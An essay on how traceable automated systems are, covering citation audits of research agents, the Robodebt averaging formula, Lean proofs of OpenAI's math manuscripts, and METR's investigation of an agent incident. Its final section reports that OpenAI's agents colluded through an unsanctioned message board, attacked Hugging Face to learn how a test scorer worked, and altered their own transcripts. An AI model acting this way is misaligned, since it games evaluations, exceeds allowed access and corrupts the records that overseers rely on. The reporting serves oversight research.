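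A source can also be real but have little to do with the subject. *BizSage* (2026) compares a business research system of the same name with several others, using 20 literature surveys from each system. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. Several other systems gave no references. BizSage invented none of its 894 references, by its developers' own count.

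*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two other tests. In one, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used questions from users of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different tasks and scoring, so the lower score in the second doesn't mean that citations have got worse.

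All these audits compare a claim with its cited source, but a match doesn't establish that the model got the claim from there. Suppose a bank's AI assistant tells a loan officer that income must be at least three times the instalments, and links to a page of the lending manual that contains this rule. The model may have learned during training that lenders often use a multiple of three, written the sentence from that, and attached the page because it matched. To find out, someone could change the 3 in the manual to a 4 and ask again. If the answer is still 3, the manual wasn't the basis for it. The officer would have no reason to suspect this until the bank changed its rule, and then only if he opened the link.

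Readers often don't need to know how a tool produced its answer to check the sources it cites. A judge, like anyone else, can read a ruling to see whether it supports the lawyer's argument. But the reader can't tell from a correct link what the tool left out. If the tool found four rulings against the client and one in her favour, and cited only the favourable one, that citation would still pass an audit.

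*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link each key claim to specific evidence and show any evidence that contradicts it. The paper argues that a log of the agent's actions is not enough. That is true for a reader in a hurry, but if the agent leaves out contradicting evidence, a reviewer would find it through the log of its searches.

### A simple formula and 381,000 people

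The Australian government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme used no language model, and its central calculation can be written in one line. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

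The comparison relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. In simplified form,

$$\text{debt} = \sum_{t \in T}\left[\,b_t - B\!\left(\frac{Y}{26}\right)\right]$$

where $Y$ is the person's income for the year, $T$ is the set of fortnights in which she claimed a benefit, $b_t$ is the benefit she received in fortnight $t$, and $B(y)$ is the benefit due to someone with a fortnightly income of $y$.

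A hypothetical student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other half. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. She has no income while claiming, so she is entitled to the full $500. The formula averages her $13,000 in earnings over the whole year, as if she had earned $500 every fortnight, which reduces her benefit to $300. She therefore appears to owe $200 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $2,600 in total, although she reported everything correctly.

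An expert who analysed the averaging method for the later inquiry explained in The Conversation that it effectively assumed stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. It is particularly unlikely for students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme's averaging did not produce accurate results.

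The calculation was traceable and bounded, since anyone with the figures could have rerun it. But whether the student owed money depended on when she had earned her income, and the formula used a yearly total, which doesn't show that. Limits on a system's inputs can exclude an applicant's neighbourhood, but they can also exclude the fact that would clear her.

A notice that stated the assumed $500 a fortnight would have helped the student to object. She would still have needed evidence of what she earned in each fortnight, perhaps five-year-old payslips. Even if she had won, the department could have kept using the same formula for everyone else.

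Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-tier decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging. Despite these decisions and several inquiries by oversight agencies, the Robodebt scheme stayed in place from 2015–16 until 2019, when the Federal Court ruled it unlawful.

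The Royal Commission, which the government set up in 2022 under Catherine Holmes, received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard evidence from 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal (The New Daily, 2023). Even a perfect log of the calculation wouldn't have contained that advice. Kroll's broader sense of traceability includes it because it covers how people made the system.

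Holmes concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", SBS reported. According to The New Daily, the scheme wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government that received the report referred to more than 500,000 victims. The two counts may differ because some people received a notice but never paid. In the same statement, the government blamed ministers of the previous government for dismissing warnings for almost five years. Although this accusation comes from the ministers' political opponents, the tribunal decisions suggest that there were many warnings.

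Robodebt was traceable but not accountable. Its formula was easy to examine, but the government had no lawful justification for it, and a successful challenge changed only the challenger's debt. Recording the steps in more detail would not have helped with either problem. To fix them, someone with the power to stop the scheme needed to be obliged to respond when the tribunal rejected its method.

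### Machine-checked proofs and unchecked papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was including versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and would add more Lean versions as it obtained them. About 42% of the main results had one, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Anyone can download the files, and when OpenAI corrects a manuscript, the earlier version stays public.

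A Lean file states a theorem formally and gives a proof. The checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can rerun the check, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. But Lean doesn't check the paper's English text, so people still have to establish that the formal theorem means what the paper claims.

A formal proof sometimes doesn't establish the claim it is meant to verify. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection whose claim requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits "two-dimensional". Omitting a condition strengthens a theorem about every object of some kind but weakens a theorem that such an object exists, in which case the formal proof no longer establishes the original claim. The project's documentation acknowledges the omission, so a careful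 reader can find it.

The written argument may also be wrong when the theorem is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of the polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1,$$

which is never negative for $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong: at $x = 0$ it gives −1, while $p(0) = 1$. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. Lean accepted it, but this confirmed only the theorem and not the proof that the user had written.

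Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had published it a month before the 722 manuscripts. One estimate in the paper is

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

Each side measures how large a function and its derivatives can get, up to the order shown. The corresponding Lean code uses $m+5$ instead of $m+4$. Its result is weaker because it requires information about one more derivative to reach the same conclusion. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

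Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof supports the paper's conclusion by another route, much as a post-hoc explanation supports a decision, and someone still has to check the paper's own steps.

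The group also argues that faithful translation in general is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem no program can solve. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a program can still help check a single paper. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which part of the Navier–Stokes proof worried them, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes.

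Mismatches are fairly common in other projects. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), which tests a different system, four experts compared 494 Lean items with their 20 source papers and found 21 items that did not match, all of which Lean had accepted. That is only 4.3% of the items, but it averages about one mismatch per paper.

People also make mistakes when they formalise theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that researchers formalised by hand and reviewed. They then had AI models search for errors. The models found mistakes in the formalisations of 11 papers, and found that assumptions were missing from the published versions of seven others. The researchers confirmed the findings by hand and corrected the files.

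Outside review of the 722 manuscripts has barely begun. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. Lean would catch a sign error like this in any formalised argument.

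Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says an internal audit found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. An internal audit didn't require publication, but outsiders could find errors only because the manuscripts were public, so who found the problems matters for judging the release.

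*MechAlign* (2026) covers 201 theorems from 173 of OpenAI's Lean projects. It compares each theorem with the description in the project's own comments. Nobody had independently checked those descriptions against the manuscripts, so the paper treats any differences from the manuscripts as candidates that still need checking.

Reading the papers takes longer than running Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 on formalisation and verification. Seven weeks later, mathematicians were still trying to follow the solution. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts junk that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to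 be correct or fixable, and worries mainly about the ones without a Lean proof.

OpenAI has released much less about how the model found its results. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups. It didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says a single prompt to a single agent produced nearly every paper, but Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can run the model. Mathematicians can therefore confirm that a formal theorem is true, but not how much help the model had.

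A later release shows that code can help experts examine a claim even without a paper. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who later published the Lean code but not the document. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, one that the official description of the million-dollar prize problem explicitly excludes. Other experts may read the code differently, but they can debate it more precisely than they could a press release.

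### Logs of an attack by AI agents

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing events from the logs. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought.

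These records were enough to establish the main events. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The board started on 8 July and the attack on 11 July. Many of the first agents to look for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. The investigators also used the logs to divide the activity between models, and Redwood Research attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

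METR concludes that the attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, not at stealing answers. This conclusion is less certain than the dates and numbers because it relies partly on the agents' stated reasoning, which can leave out a cause of their behavior. The messages provide some independent support. Because other agents acted on them, they are evidence of what the group was working on, even if no agent fully described its own reasons.

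Some of the records were false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and looked for ways to alter them. METR found small-scale alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An execution trace is reliable evidence only if the agent can't change it, and METR could count only the alterations it detected.

Other records were missing, and the agents used channels that the data didn't fully cover. METR doesn't know why many transcripts end early on 12 July. OpenAI had limited the investigation to a period ending on 13 July, and nearly all the data were from the last week of that period. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation didn't cover either.

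The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in full, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Readers of the report can't check METR's account of the motive against the full transcripts, because OpenAI allowed METR to quote no more than 30 passages from the chains of thought. Other passages appear only in paraphrase. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text.

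The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Running the models would let investigators do experiments that a log can't replace, such as repeating the test in a sealed environment, without the impossible tasks, to see whether the agents still looked for ways to cheat.

### What nobody counted

None of these cases has a control group. Robodebt led to a royal commission with 303 hours of hearings because it failed. Benefit formulas that work don't get such inquiries, so we can't conclude from Robodebt that simple formulas treat people worse than language models would. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents, but that number means little unless we also know how many times agents ran without an incident.

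Most of the failed attempts at mathematics are not public, though the successes are. OpenAI has given statistics on its attempts, but Sutherland wants it to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The citation audits are more balanced because they count both good and bad citations. But they compare products that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of attaching sources.

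OpenAI's collection would allow a rough comparison, because only some of its results have Lean proofs. Mathematicians could draw a random sample of manuscripts with a Lean proof and another without, check the written arguments equally carefully, and count the serious errors in each sample. The formalised results may have been easier, so the samples would need to be similar in subject and length. The mathematicians also should not know which manuscripts have a Lean proof, since they might read those less closely.
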